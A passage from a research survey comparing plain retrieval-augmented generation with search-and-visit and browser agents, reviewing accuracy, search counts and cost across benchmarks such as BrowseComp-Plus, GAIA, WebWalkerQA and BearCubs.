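| Plain RAG with BM25 | 81.3 | 54.8 | 1 | 5,800 |
| Raw-file agent | 87.1 | 36.9 | 36.1 | 895,000 |
| Agent with BM25 | 90.1 | 69.4 | 5.8 | 101,000 |

This is an unusually clean measurement of what an agent adds to plain RAG. In the full collection, letting the agent search again and read further added 14.6 points (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 20.1) and took about 17 times as many tokens. Giving the agent ranked search added 32.5 points and cut its token use by almost 90%.

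The raw-file agent's weakness was finding documents. In the full collection, it found at least one relevant document for 39% of questions, compared with 72% for plain RAG. When it found one, it scored 85.9, compared with 73.8 for plain RAG when that system found one. These scores cover different sets of questions, and the agent's may have been easier, but it does not appear to have had trouble reading the documents it found.

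The collection favours BM25 in some respects. Questions about a company are full of exact names and terms, and the misleading documents resemble the right ones in meaning, which makes them hard to tell apart with dense retrieval. Dense retrieval scored only 29.9 in the full collection. When Wang and colleagues reworded the questions, plain RAG with BM25 scored 63.9 in the smallest collection and the raw-file agent scored 73.3. Rewording does more harm to a system limited to a single query than to one that can search again with other words.

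Extra searching also had a drawback on questions that had no answer in the collection. The one-search systems usually declined to answer these when their passages gave no support, while the raw-file agent was more likely to keep exploring and then give an unsupported answer.

### BrowseComp-Plus

BrowseComp-Plus is closer to web search than tests on company files are. It pairs 830 questions from BrowseComp, the live-web test, with a fixed set of 100,195 web documents. The documents average about 5,200 words, much longer than the passages in HotpotQA. Each question has an average of 6.1 documents labelled as evidence, of which 2.9 contain the answer. At most about 5,100 documents therefore support any of the answers, and the other 95% are distractors.

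Studies that use this collection mostly compare agents with one another. The closest result to a plain RAG score is a baseline listed by Java and colleagues, in which Qwen3-32B averaged 0.94 searches per question and answered 10.7% correctly. They also list OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b at three levels of reasoning effort. It scored 14.1% with 1.9 searches at low effort, 30.5% with 13.6 at medium, and 35.1% with 23.9 at high. Some of this improvement may come from the extra reasoning rather than the extra searches. Low scores with one or two searches are still to be expected, because the answers depend on bridge entities, as Tsymboi, Latypov and colleagues note in *T-Search* (2026).

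Agents with better models and tools did far better in 2026. *Rethinking Agentic Search with PI-SERINI* (Hsu, Yang and Lin, 2026) introduces Pi-Serini, an agent with three tools. One runs a BM25 search, saves up to 1,000 ranked results and shows the model excerpts from the top five. The other two let the model look further down a saved list or read part of a document. *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* (Zhuang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) introduces RISE, which copies the results of each BM25 search into a working folder that the model explores with ordinary file commands. RISE also adds a table of contents with line numbers to every document, so that the model can jump to a section.

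The table compares their results with those of simpler agents. Hsu and colleagues give the cost of a whole run, and the table shows that cost divided by 830. The search-only agent comes from the original BrowseComp-Plus experiments. The last four rows come from Zhuang and colleagues' sample of 100 questions, which has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

| System | Model | Questions | Accuracy | Searches per question | Cost per question |
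|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-only agent, BM25 | GPT-5 | 830 | 58.3% | 23.2 | $0.48 |
| Search-only agent, dense retrieval | GPT-5 | 830 | 73.0% | 21.7 | $0.43 |
| Pi-Serini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 830 | 68.1% | 26.1 | $0.03 |
| Pi-Serini | GPT-5 | 830 | 74.6% | 11.1 | $0.11 |
| Pi-Serini | GPT-5.5 | 830 | 83.1% | 13.5 | $0.35 |
| Search-and-visit agent, BM25 | GPT-5.4-mini | 100 | 68% | 37.0 | $0.46 |
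| Raw-file agent | GPT-5.4-mini | 100 | 78% | None (90 file commands) | $1.10 |
| RISE | GPT-5.4-mini | 100 | 78% | 13.1 | $0.28 |
| RISE | GPT-5.4 | 100 | 82% | 11.0 | $1.25 |

When both used GPT-5, Pi-Serini was 16 points more accurate than the search-only agent with BM25, made about half as many searches and cost less than a quarter as much. Its scaffold also makes good use of the provider's cache, which served more than four-fifths of the tokens in tests with GPT-5.4.

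The cost of further accuracy then depends on the choice of model. Moving Pi-Serini from DeepSeek-V4-Flash to GPT-5 cost about $1.22 per extra correct answer, and moving from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 cost about $2.79. Both amounts are small if a person would otherwise spend an hour on the question.

RISE matched the raw-file agent's accuracy at a quarter of the cost, even though Zhuang and colleagues allowed the raw-file agent three times as many model calls. The costs exclude the tables of contents, which another model wrote in advance for about $0.0014 per document, or about $140 for the collection. The tables of contents made little measurable difference, and RISE with GPT-5.4-mini scored 77% without them.

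The search-and-visit agent trailed RISE by ten points with this model. It gave no answer to 12 of the 100 questions, sometimes because it had filled its context. With Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, the gap was five points, too small to mean much on 100 questions.

Zhuang and colleagues also enlarged the collection to a million documents. Their system, without the tables of contents, scored 81% with GPT-5.4-mini, slightly more than before. They tested the raw-file agent only with the smaller GPT-5.4-nano. Its accuracy fell from 71% to 60%, and it ran out of time on 33 of the 100 questions. Wang and colleagues' finding about unranked file search therefore holds on web documents too.

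*A New Role for Relevance* (2026) improved accuracy on the same 100 questions. Its agent ranks the documents with a dense retriever, runs the file-search command on them in that order, and re-ranks the matching excerpts before passing them to the model. With GPT-5.4, it answered 91% of the questions correctly, compared with 82% for RISE. It made about 25 tool calls per question, only one or two of which searched the whole collection.

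### How much comes from the retriever and how much from the loop

These studies changed the retriever and the loop separately often enough to compare the effects of each. The table lists experiments that kept most other parts of the system the same.

| Setting | Change | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company documents, Qwen3.6-27B | From one BM25 search to an agent that starts with the same search | 54.8 | 69.4 |
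| Company documents, Qwen3.6-27B | From unranked file search to BM25, both in an agent | 36.9 | 69.4 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5 | From BM25 to dense retrieval in a search-only agent | 58.3 | 73.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5.4 | From default to tuned BM25 in Pi-Serini | 64.0 | 82.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5.4-mini | From dense retrieval to BM25 in RISE | 69 | 77 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, average of five models | From a fixed search tool to searches that the agent programs itself | 47.9 | 55.5 |

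The choice of retriever clearly matters, but the results do not show that either BM25 or dense retrieval is better in general. With the search-only agent, dense retrieval scored 15 points higher than BM25. Hsu and colleagues attribute much of this gap to poor BM25 settings. BM25 has two main parameters. One controls how much repeated uses of a word add to a document's score, and the other controls how strongly the score corrects for document length. The usual values suit short passages, and adjusting them for long web documents raised accuracy from 64% to 82% on a sample of 100 questions. Hsu and colleagues chose the new values using questions from BrowseComp-Plus, so the gain might be smaller on another collection.

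RISE gives the opposite ranking. *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* reported 77% with BM25, and *A New Role for Relevance* tested the same design with a dense retriever and reported 69%. But while a search-only agent depends on the top five results, the retriever in RISE only has to get a document into a folder of several thousand files, where the model can find it by other means.

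Tsymboi and colleagues compared retrievers using the same trained agent. They measured the share of the known evidence that appeared in the ten passages the agent finally selected, not the accuracy of an answer. Averaged over seven question sets, this share ranged from 49% with a small dense retriever to 63% with a larger one combined with a re-ranker. BM25 was the worst retriever on BrowseComp-Plus (English and Russian versions combined) but the best on two other benchmarks.

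Training the agent mattered about as much. Tsymboi and colleagues' training raised the average share of evidence from 42% to 56% with the same retriever and scaffold, so the improvement came from the model's choices of what to search for, what to keep and when to stop.

A capable model can also make up for a weak retriever. McCleary and Ghawaly replaced BM25 with combined search and a re-ranker on HotpotQA, allowing unlimited searches. The change added 17.9 points for Qwen 3 14B but only 1.1 for o4-mini, which already scored near the maximum.

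A search tool can find the right document without showing the agent the relevant part. Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Programmatic Search Agents*, traced supporting passages through a conventional search tool, which retrieves documents, re-ranks them and returns selected passages. The agent never read 42.7% of the supporting passages that reached the final selection step.

They then replayed some of these searches and swapped one returned passage for a supporting passage from the same document. The swap raised accuracy by 16.7 points and cut the number of later search decisions by 64% when the original results contained no supporting passage, but it brought no net gain when they already contained some support. The experiment relied on knowing the right passages, which no real system does, so it measures the most that better selection could achieve on those questions.

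The paper's own remedy is to let the agent write short programs that search, filter, re-rank and choose what to display. On all 830 questions, this raised average accuracy across five models from 47.9% to 55.5% with the same underlying retriever. Gains for individual models ranged from 3.7 to 15.1 percentage points. When the agent instead had to call the same operations as separate tools, one stage at a time, the average was only 48.1%.

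More turns did not have the same effect. On a sample of 128 questions, Qian and colleagues let an agent with the conventional search tool take 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 turns. Its accuracy stayed between 31% and 39%, while the text in its last step grew from about 32,000 tokens to 142,000. Extra turns helped only the programming agent, which was not limited to conventional searches. It was slightly less accurate than the conventional agent at 10 turns but 12 to 13 points more accurate from 30 turns onwards.

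Pi-Serini has a similar bottleneck. With GPT-5.5, its saved lists contained 94.7% of the evidence documents, but the model looked at excerpts from only 73.6%. Hsu and colleagues conclude that further progress may depend less on the retriever than on helping the agent use what it has already found.

Other parts of the scaffold can affect scores more than all of this. Wang and colleagues ran the same model on the same raw files in three scaffolds, each with its own loop and stopping rule. Their own scaffold scored 86.3 and OpenAI's Codex scored 43.9. Plain RAG can therefore score higher or lower than an agent, depending on which agent is tested.

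The retriever and the loop do not make fixed contributions, because the value of each depends on the other. A loop adds little if every search returns poor results, and an agent that reads only the top results gains little from a long ranked list. The fairest estimate of the loop's own contribution is still about 15 points, from the matched control on company documents. The loop probably contributes much more on questions as indirect as those in BrowseComp-Plus, because systems that search only once or twice do poorly there.

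### What a fixed collection cannot show about the web

The BrowseComp-Plus collection contains the evidence for every question, so an agent that keeps searching has a reasonable chance of finding it. On the web, the page it needs may have disappeared, may require a login or may never have existed, so the agent has to decide when to give up. Only a test with unanswerable questions, like the company test, measures how well it makes that decision.

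Researchers also control the search engine in these experiments. Hsu and colleagues could adjust BM25 for long documents and save 1,000 results at a time. A developer who buys searches from a commercial provider usually cannot change the ranking, gets a short list of results and pays for each query. Local searches cost almost nothing, so the dollar figures above are mostly model fees.

Enlarging the collection does not fully imitate the web either, because the result depends on which documents are added. Zhuang and colleagues added 900,000 educational web pages, and their system's accuracy did not fall. *A New Role for Relevance* also expanded the collection to a million documents, but with long, noisy pages, and RISE scored 69% on it. Neither set resembles the pages that cause errors on the live web, such as a page with last year's opening times for the right museum, or a dozen sites that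 copy the same mistake.

Models can answer some of the questions in these sets from memory. In Java and colleagues' experiment, the model answered 28% of HotpotQA questions without any documents, so its scores with search do not measure retrieval alone. Memory helps much less with a question about this week's ferry times, but experiments on a fixed collection cannot include such a question.

Above all, the documents are text with nothing to click, so none of these experiments includes a browser agent. Whether or not a copy of the Tarnmouth museum's page included the March timetable, a browser agent could do no more with it than any other system. The experiments can show what repeated searching adds to plain RAG, but measuring the value of operating a page requires tests on working websites.

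## Plain RAG and search-and-visit agents on the live web

Experiments on the live web are harder to interpret than those on fixed collections, but they are closer to what users experience. Several groups have run them with only text tools, so we can compare plain RAG with search-and-visit agents but not with browser agents.

### The same model with different search tools

The most detailed comparison uses Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B on two question sets, WebWalkerQA and the 103 text-only questions in GAIA's validation set. *WebDancer* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for the model with no tools, with plain RAG, and as a ReAct agent before and after training it to search. *Model-Document Protocol for AI Search* (Qian and Liu, 2025) adds two forms of RAG that are more elaborate. The table gives the percentage of questions each system answered correctly.

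| System, all using QwQ-32B | How it gets information | GAIA | WebWalkerQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book model | From memory | 22.3 | 4.3 |
| Plain RAG | Retrieved passages | 32.0 | 31.2 |
| RAG with query planning | Passages for planned queries | 32.0 | 32.5 |
| Iterative RAG | Passages from repeated rounds | 35.0 | 31.5 |
| Untrained ReAct agent | Search and visit | 37.8 | 24.1 |
| Search-o1 | Searches during reasoning, with extracts from the results | 39.8 | 34.1 |
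| WebThinker, untrained | A helper that searches and opens further pages | 44.7 | 41.9 |
| WebThinker, trained | The same | 48.5 | 46.5 |
| WebDancer, trained | Search and visit | 51.5 | 47.9 |

WebDancer's search tool returns ten titles and snippets. Its visit tool takes a URL and a goal, and a second model returns the relevant evidence with a summary. *Web$hell* (2026) describes the other two agents, Search-o1 and WebThinker. Search-o1 passes retrieved text through a module that extracts what is relevant to the query and the reasoning so far. WebThinker uses an explorer for all information gathering, which can run more searches and open more pages before it returns its results.

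One GAIA question asks which animals mentioned in two named researchers' papers on a bacterium also appear in a 2021 study cited in the bacterium's Wikipedia article. It identifies the bacterium only as the *alvei* species of the genus named for Copenhagen. Qian and Liu's agent identified the genus from memory. It then searched for the papers with four queries, retrieved 36 pages and read 13. That first stage took 8,900 tokens of reasoning and 227,200 tokens of document processing, most of which a smaller, cheaper model can handle.

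The table gives only weak support for preferring the untrained agent to plain RAG. The agent leads by six of the 103 GAIA questions, but the closed-book model's score differs by the same amount between the two papers (22.3% in one and 16.5% in the other). On WebWalkerQA, the agent is seven points behind plain RAG, which is more than sampling error alone would usually produce on 680 questions.

Qian and Liu's scores for plain RAG and the QwQ-32B ReAct agent are the same as those in *WebDancer* at every level of difficulty, apart from one rounding difference. The scores agree even though *WebDancer* describes its GAIA scores as verdicts from a model judge and Qian and Liu describe theirs as exact matches. Qian and Liu also say they took some baseline results from earlier papers and reran others, but they don't mark which. These rows are almost certainly copies, so they don't independently confirm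 the result. Qian, Cao and Liu (2026) print the same rows again in *MemoBrain*, so the three papers contain one set of measurements.

One of the copied rows also has the wrong label. Qian and Liu give 40.7% on GAIA and 38.4% on WebWalkerQA for a ReAct agent using Qwen2.5-32B, an older model that does not produce long reasoning. *WebDancer* reports those scores for the agent after training, and 31.0% and 31.9% before training.

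Even the original numbers may not come from a single experiment. The caption in *WebDancer* refers to "reported results of baselines", so the plain RAG score may come from another group that used a different search engine on a different date. Such differences matter on the live web. Wu and colleagues found that their agent's scores barely changed when they varied the randomness of its output, and they attribute much of its instability to changes in the web. Someone would have to run both methods in the same period with the same search engine to settle whether ReAct loses to plain RAG with QwQ-32B.

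Qian and Liu tested their own agent on a saved collection of about 100,000 web pages, where it scored 50.5% on GAIA and 53.1% on WebWalkerQA. They had built the collection by running the agent five times on each question set with a real search engine. They report that the agent was slow, unstable and substantially less accurate on the live web.

### Why WebWalkerQA can favour a single search

Wu, Yin and colleagues based WebWalkerQA's questions on pages deep within the websites of conferences, organisations, universities and games. Answering each question requires facts from one or two of these pages, and the harder questions generally rely on deeper pages.

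A single search can return a page that is four clicks from the home page if the search engine has indexed the page and the question contains the right words. The scores by difficulty fit this explanation.

| Model | System | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Plain RAG | 36.9 | 26.1 | 33.5 | 31.2 |
| QwQ-32B | Untrained ReAct agent | 35.6 | 29.1 | 13.2 | 24.1 |
| QwQ-32B | WebDancer | 52.5 | 59.6 | 35.4 | 47.9 |
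| Qwen2.5-32B | Plain RAG | 23.1 | 14.3 | 11.3 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Untrained ReAct agent | 35.6 | 38.7 | 22.5 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | WebDancer | 44.3 | 46.7 | 29.2 | 38.4 |

With QwQ-32B, plain RAG did better on hard questions than on medium ones. The untrained agent scored close to plain RAG on easy and medium questions, and nearly all of its deficit came from the hard ones. Even the trained agent beat plain RAG by only two points on the hard questions.

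With Qwen2.5-32B, the untrained agent scored twice as high as plain RAG, so the result for QwQ-32B reflects that model more than it reflects ReAct. QwQ-32B was better than Qwen2.5-32B at answering from passages but worse at running the loop. This may be because, as Wu and colleagues found, models that produce long chains of reasoning sometimes invent an observation instead of waiting for the tool to return one. They also note that the related model QwQ-Plus had never been trained on a history of earlier steps.

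Plain RAG can also be improved without an agent loop. Qian and Liu's iterative RAG scored 30.9% on WebWalkerQA with Qwen2.5-32B, one point below the untrained agent, but trailed it by seven points on GAIA. The plain RAG score of 15.3% on WebWalkerQA is copied from another source and the iterative score apparently is not, so some of the improvement may come from a better search set-up.

Wu, Yin and colleagues also tested whether following links improves on search alone. In their WebWalker agent, one model chooses which links to open, while a second keeps notes on useful information and decides when there is enough to answer. Adding these notes to the passages a RAG system retrieved raised accuracy at every level of difficulty, especially on questions that need more than one page. Allowing more clicks also raised accuracy, up to a point.

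A search finds the right site among millions, and following links leads to pages on that site that the search engine ranks too low or hasn't indexed. WebThinker's explorer can do both, and even without training it scored 41.9%, eight points above Search-o1, which works from what its searches return. The two agents also differ in other ways, so link-following may not explain the whole gap.

### Training a model to search

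A general model may never have been trained on long searches. That training requires questions that take many steps to answer, and most existing question sets are too small or too easy. Wu and colleagues generated their own questions in two ways. In the first, a program collected pages by following links through websites, and GPT-4o wrote questions about them.

The second method starts with a simple question and adds hops. A model picks a name in the question, searches for information about it, and replaces the name with a description. For example, a question about the museum in Tarnmouth could become one about the museum in Edda Marlow's birthplace. A second round could replace Marlow's name with "the designer of the Veldry Point lighthouse". The answer stays the same, but a system now has to find two other facts first.

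Wu and colleagues then collected trajectories from GPT-4o and QwQ-Plus and kept those that reached the right answer and passed checks for repetition and logic. They trained their own models to reproduce the thoughts and actions in these trajectories, but not the observations, since those come from tools. Finally, they trained the models with reinforcement learning on new questions. Nine-tenths of the reward depended on a correct answer and one-tenth on correctly formatted tool calls.

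Training raised QwQ-32B's score by 14 points on GAIA and 24 on WebWalkerQA, with the same loop and the same kinds of tools. For Qwen2.5-32B, the gains were 10 and 7 points. The size of QwQ-32B's gains is uncertain because *MemoBrain* quotes the trained agent at 46.6% on GAIA and 43.2% on WebWalkerQA, about five points lower on each, but there is little doubt that training raised the scores.

QwQ-32B improved mostly by imitating good trajectories. Reinforcement learning afterwards made its answers more consistent but hardly more accurate. When trained with reinforcement learning without the imitation stage, the model solved only 5% of GAIA questions, even with three attempts at each.

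Training did not make the agent reliable. The best version answered 51.5% of GAIA questions correctly on a single attempt. With three attempts per question, it got at least one right answer on 64.1%, but this improvement only helps a user who can recognise the right answer. Separately, Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for ten passes over 69 successful trajectories from GAIA's development set. The model answered only 37.4% of that set correctly, which suggests that memorising a successful trajectory does not ensure that the agent can repeat it.

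By late 2026, researchers could train much smaller models to search well. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, using only reinforcement learning and no trajectories from a stronger model. Its average accuracy over ten research benchmarks rose from 30.8% to 49.3%, according to Le Fil IA's automated news summary, also titled *DR Tulu 2* (2026). Tongyi DeepResearch, the strongest earlier open agent that Chen and colleagues tested, has 30 billion parameters and averaged 39.6%.

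DR-Tulu2-4B's training allowed long searches, with a context of 128,000 tokens and up to 150 tool calls per attempt. According to Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, earlier open agents trained with contexts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens and, in some cases, as few as ten tool calls per attempt.

Running that many live searches would have been slow and expensive, so Chen and colleagues built a simulated web. They had an agent write questions from a collection of documents and predicted the queries a model would try when answering them. They then downloaded pages for those queries once and served them from a local index. In their comparison, this cut the search fees for training from $4,548 to $17.52 and the time each attempt spent waiting for search results from 186 seconds to 0.8.

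The skill also carried over to the live web, where the version trained in simulation on saved pages averaged 38.2%, compared with 35.4% for a version trained on the live web and 27.5% for the untrained model. Training on saved pages therefore did not lower accuracy in this experiment. It worked best when the collection included pages fetched for the likely queries, and a fixed collection such as Wikipedia gave worse results.

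Training with a weaker retriever also produced a better agent than training with a strong dense retriever. Chen and colleagues report that the agent became more persistent. An agent whose first search usually succeeds gets little practice at recovering from failed searches, which happen often on the live web.

### BrowseComp's questions and its first scores

OpenAI released BrowseComp in April 2025 to test persistence of this kind. Its question writers started with the answer, such as a person or a paper, and described it through several details that each fit many candidates. An invented example is "Which engineer was a harbour pilot's daughter, designed a lighthouse and was born in a town that now has a maritime museum?" Once someone suggests Edda Marlow, the answer takes a few minutes to check, but finding her is much harder because the question gives no name to search for.

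The writers checked that a few simple searches did not bring up the answer on the first page of results. People who later attempted the questions gave up on about 70% of them after two hours.

At launch, GPT-4o scored 0.6% without browsing and 1.9% with it. OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to research questions on the web, scored 51.5%. GPT-4o's scores are low partly because the writers kept only questions that existing models had failed to answer. Even so, being able to search and open pages raised its score by only 1.3 percentage points.

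The table sets these scores beside those of later agents.

| System | Date | Tools and context handling | BrowseComp score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | April 2025 | None | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o with browsing | April 2025 | Web browsing, no special training for research | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | April 2025 | Web research agent trained by reinforcement learning | 51.5% |
| WebDancer | May 2025 | Search and visit, with pages summarised | 3.8% |
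| DR-Tulu2-4B | December 2026 | Search agent trained with a 128,000-token context | 44.6% |
| MaxSail, 35 billion parameters | December 2026 | Search agent with VeriMax context management | 86.9% |

The last score, an average over eight runs, comes from *MaxSail* (Zeng, 2026). The model uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token, so it needs little compute for its size. Zeng trained it on difficult questions built by choosing the answer first, much as BrowseComp's writers did, and then applied reinforcement learning. This improved its success rate and reduced its rounds and tool calls. VeriMax, the method that manages its context, checks candidate answers and uses the results to guide further searching.

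Small models can therefore now do well on BrowseComp, but a score of 86.9% does not mean that web research is nearly solved. The same system scored 48.3% on LoHoSearch, a set of questions that Zeng kept out of development. Some BrowseComp answers have also leaked onto the web, which may have raised the later scores.

DR-Tulu2-4B scored higher on BrowseComp-Plus, the fixed-collection version of BrowseComp, than on the live web. Le Fil IA reports its BrowseComp-Plus score as 53.1%. BrowseComp-Plus has fewer questions, and its collection always contains the evidence, so the gap between the two scores doesn't directly measure how much harder live search is.

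Context handling makes the scores still harder to compare. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, uses a rule called "discard-all" on BrowseComp. When the context reaches 95,000 tokens, the scaffold deletes every earlier tool call and result. The search can then run well past the model's context limit, but an agent that had found Marlow's birthplace and not written it down would have to find it again. *Jais 3* states that the scaffold differs between the models in its BrowseComp comparison, so their scores "are not strictly comparable".

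Tools vary too. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) gives every model a search tool and a visit tool, but some also get a Python interpreter, Google Scholar or Google Maps. *HyperBrowseComp* (2026) is more useful for comparing kinds of system because it includes one setting with no web tools, one with the provider's built-in search but no way to open pages, and one with both search and page fetching.

### How much comes from the model, the training and the scaffold

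WebDancer scored 3.8% on BrowseComp and MaxSail scored 86.9%, but they differ in base model, training and scaffold, so we cannot tell from these scores how much each change contributed. Results on GAIA and WebWalkerQA give a rough idea of what each can contribute. Qian and colleagues tested agents built on different models, with and without MemoBrain, a separate 8-billion-parameter model that manages the agent's context.

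| Agent | What is different | GAIA | WebWalkerQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B in a ReAct loop | Starting point | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| GLM-4.6 | Much larger general model | 63.1 | 58.2 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch, 30B-A3B | Same size as the starting point, trained to search | 68.9 | 68.2 |
| GLM-4.6 with MemoBrain | Larger model and better context handling | 71.8 | 66.5 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch with MemoBrain | Search training and better context handling | 74.5 | 69.6 |

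A small model trained to search scored 36 points higher on GAIA and 43 points higher on WebWalkerQA than an untrained model of the same size. A much larger general model scored 30 and 33 points higher than the untrained small model. The second comparison does not isolate model size, because the agents may also differ in their prompts and tools, and developers now train many general models to use tools. All of these gains are far larger than the few points that separate plain RAG from the untrained QwQ-32B agent on GAIA.

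MemoBrain's own effect is easier to isolate because Qian and colleagues tested the same agents with and without it. After each stage, MemoBrain writes a short note on what the agent tried and found, and records which earlier notes the new one depends on. When the context is nearly full, it replaces the notes on a finished subtask with their conclusion. For the lighthouse agent, it would reduce the searches and visits about Marlow's early life to the fact that she was born in Tarnmouth. It also reduces failed attempts to a brief record so that the agent doesn't repeat them.

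This added about nine points on GAIA and eight on WebWalkerQA for GLM-4.6, and about six on GAIA and one on WebWalkerQA for Tongyi DeepResearch. The gains on GAIA correspond to fewer than ten questions and could be partly chance. Still, it makes sense that an agent already trained for long searches would gain less from help with its context.

In DR Tulu 2, training brought the 4-billion-parameter model to within 0.9 points of Qwen3.5-397B, a general model from the same family with nearly 100 times as many parameters. Someone who mainly needs web research may therefore be able to train a small model instead of paying for a large one. The larger model is presumably better at many other tasks, which research benchmarks don't measure.

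The scaffold can still matter. In the experiments on fixed collections, the search tools and the stopping rule had larger effects than Qian and colleagues found from context management. But on the live web, the best evidence that a loop of searches and visits clearly beats plain RAG comes from models trained to run such a loop.

### What current agents cost per question

Chen and colleagues plot the average accuracy of ten open models and agents against their cost per question, on an axis that ends at $0.25. No other system on the chart is both cheaper and more accurate than DR-Tulu2-4B. Qwen3.5-397B is slightly more accurate but costs more, and an agent built on the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super averages more than eight points lower.

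These costs assume prompt caching and that a provider would charge the same for each trained agent as for its base model. They exclude page summarizers for the open agents, so they omit part of the cost of running an agent like WebDancer, which uses a second model to shorten every page it visits.

Search fees could change the cost comparison more. Ai2 notes that a single attempt at a research task often involves over 100 searches. At the $10 per 1,000 that OpenAI and Anthropic charge, 100 searches cost $1, four times the highest value on the chart's cost axis. Other search services are cheaper. Ai2's figures of roughly 10 million queries and about $5,000 in fees for a training run suggest a price nearer five cents per 100 searches. For a small agent, the choice of search provider may therefore matter more than the price of the model.

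A frontier model costs considerably more. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 spent an average of $2.21 on each of 76 research questions, less than one cent of it on data. The DR Tulu 2 comparison used different questions, so we can't tell from the two sets of results how much accuracy the extra money buys. If the frontier model answered 30 more questions correctly per 100 than an agent costing $0.25 per question, each extra correct answer would cost about $6.50.

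An average cost also doesn't show which questions the money was spent on. GPT-6 Astra missed 31% of the available credit when the benchmark counted every question equally, but 66% when it weighted the questions by cost, so much of its spending evidently went on questions that it answered badly. Unlike plain RAG, a search-and-visit agent can spend heavily on a single question and still answer it badly, so a limit on spending per question is worth setting even when the average cost is acceptable.

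## Browser control compared with text tools

Unlike a search-and-visit agent, a browser agent can choose March from the menu on the Tarnmouth museum's page. The benefit depends on how often questions require such a step and on what the agent loses by also searching and reading through a browser. Few studies separate these two effects, because most compare whole products or change the model and the tools together.

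### Early browser agents rarely gave an answer

AssistantBench dates from 2024, and its scores are now mainly of historical interest. Yoran and colleagues tested closed-book systems, search agents and browser agents, all using GPT-4-Turbo, on 181 of the benchmark's 214 tasks, but did not test plain RAG.

Accuracy here is the average score over all tasks, with partial credit for near misses and zero for an abstention. The answer rate is the share of tasks the system answered, and precision is its average score on those tasks, so accuracy equals the answer rate times precision. For example, SPA answered 35.9% of tasks with a precision of 30.9%, which gives an accuracy of 11.1%.

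| System | Accuracy | Answer rate | Precision | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book model, no worked example | 16.5 | 53.6 | 30.7 | 6.1 |
| Closed-book model, one worked example | 22.2 | 89.5 | 24.8 | 8.3 |
| Search agent, no worked example | 11.8 | 60.2 | 19.5 | 5.5 |
| Search agent, one worked example | 10.7 | 48.1 | 22.4 | 3.9 |
| SeeAct, a browser agent | 4.1 | 15.5 | 26.3 | 2.2 |
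| SPA, a browser agent | 11.1 | 35.9 | 30.9 | 5.5 |
| Search agent (no example), then closed-book model | 18.7 | 93.9 | 19.9 | 6.6 |
| SeeAct, then closed-book model | 23.4 | 89.5 | 26.1 | 9.4 |
| SPA, then closed-book model | 25.2 | 91.7 | 27.5 | 9.9 |

The closed-book model with a worked example was twice as accurate as SPA because it answered nearly everything, although its precision was six points lower. The scoring was also generous to rough guesses. A numerical answer scores 1 minus the base-10 logarithm of the larger value divided by the smaller, so a guess of $2,000 for a fee of $1,000 earns 0.70. If only exact answers count, the closed-book model has a smaller lead, scoring 8.3% to SPA's 5.5%.

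The last three rows are fallback ensembles, in which the agent tries first and the closed-book model answers if the agent abstains. In the best ensemble, SPA's answers supply 11.1 of the 25.2 points and the closed-book answers supply 14.1. The closed-book model scores 22.2 when it works alone. If it gives the same answers in both settings, it scores about 8.1 points (22.2 − 14.1) on the tasks that SPA answered. Browsing therefore added about three points on those tasks, a small gain on a test of this size.

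The same subtraction gives the opposite result for the search agent. Its answers earned 11.8 points on tasks where the closed-book model would have earned about 15.3. The ensemble therefore did worse than the closed-book model alone, because a fallback helps only if the first system's answers are better than the ones they replace.

Yoran and colleagues also classified the errors on their 33 development tasks. SeeAct gave no answer in 97% of its errors, and SPA in 80%. The most common cause was navigation, where the agent followed a path that would never reach the answer (64% of SeeAct's errors and 37% of SPA's). In about a fifth of errors, the agent could not find or click the right element.

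The other systems made different kinds of errors. Closed-book models invented facts in 85% of their wrong answers and gave outdated ones in the rest, while 80% of the search agents' errors came from failing to retrieve the relevant information.

The browser agents did somewhat better on questions that need several Wikipedia pages. On 31 such questions from FanOutQA, SPA's accuracy was 30.0%, against 27.3% for the better search agent. SPA's precision was 48.9%, against 29.2% for the search agent, so the answers it gave were more reliable. The closed-book model still had the highest accuracy, at 40.9%, even though Yoran and colleagues had dropped the questions it answered perfectly.

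### Questions about videos, maps and games

Browser agents improved quickly after that. *BearCubs* (Song, Thai and colleagues, 2025) contains 111 questions for the live web, each with a short answer and a route to it that a person has checked. The average route takes six steps across between three and four pages. Reading and navigating text is enough for 56 of the questions. The other 55 are multimodal, meaning the answer is in something like a video, a virtual tour or an online game.

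The test includes a plain RAG system, in which a program sends the question to Google as written and gives the model up to ten titles and snippets. The table shows the percentage of questions each system answered correctly.

| System | Kind | All | Text | Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Closed-book model | 2.7 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o with Google results | Plain RAG | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
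| DeepSeek R1 | Closed-book model | 8.1 | 10.7 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 with Google results | Plain RAG | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Google Deep Research | Research agent without screen control | 23.4 | 42.9 | 3.6 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | Research agent without screen control | 36.0 | 60.7 | 10.9 |
| Anthropic Computer Use | Browser agent | 14.4 | 19.6 | 9.1 |
| OpenAI Operator | Browser agent | 23.4 | 33.9 | 12.7 |
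| ChatGPT Agent | Browser agent | 65.8 | 76.8 | 54.5 |
| People | | 84.7 | 83.6 | 85.7 |

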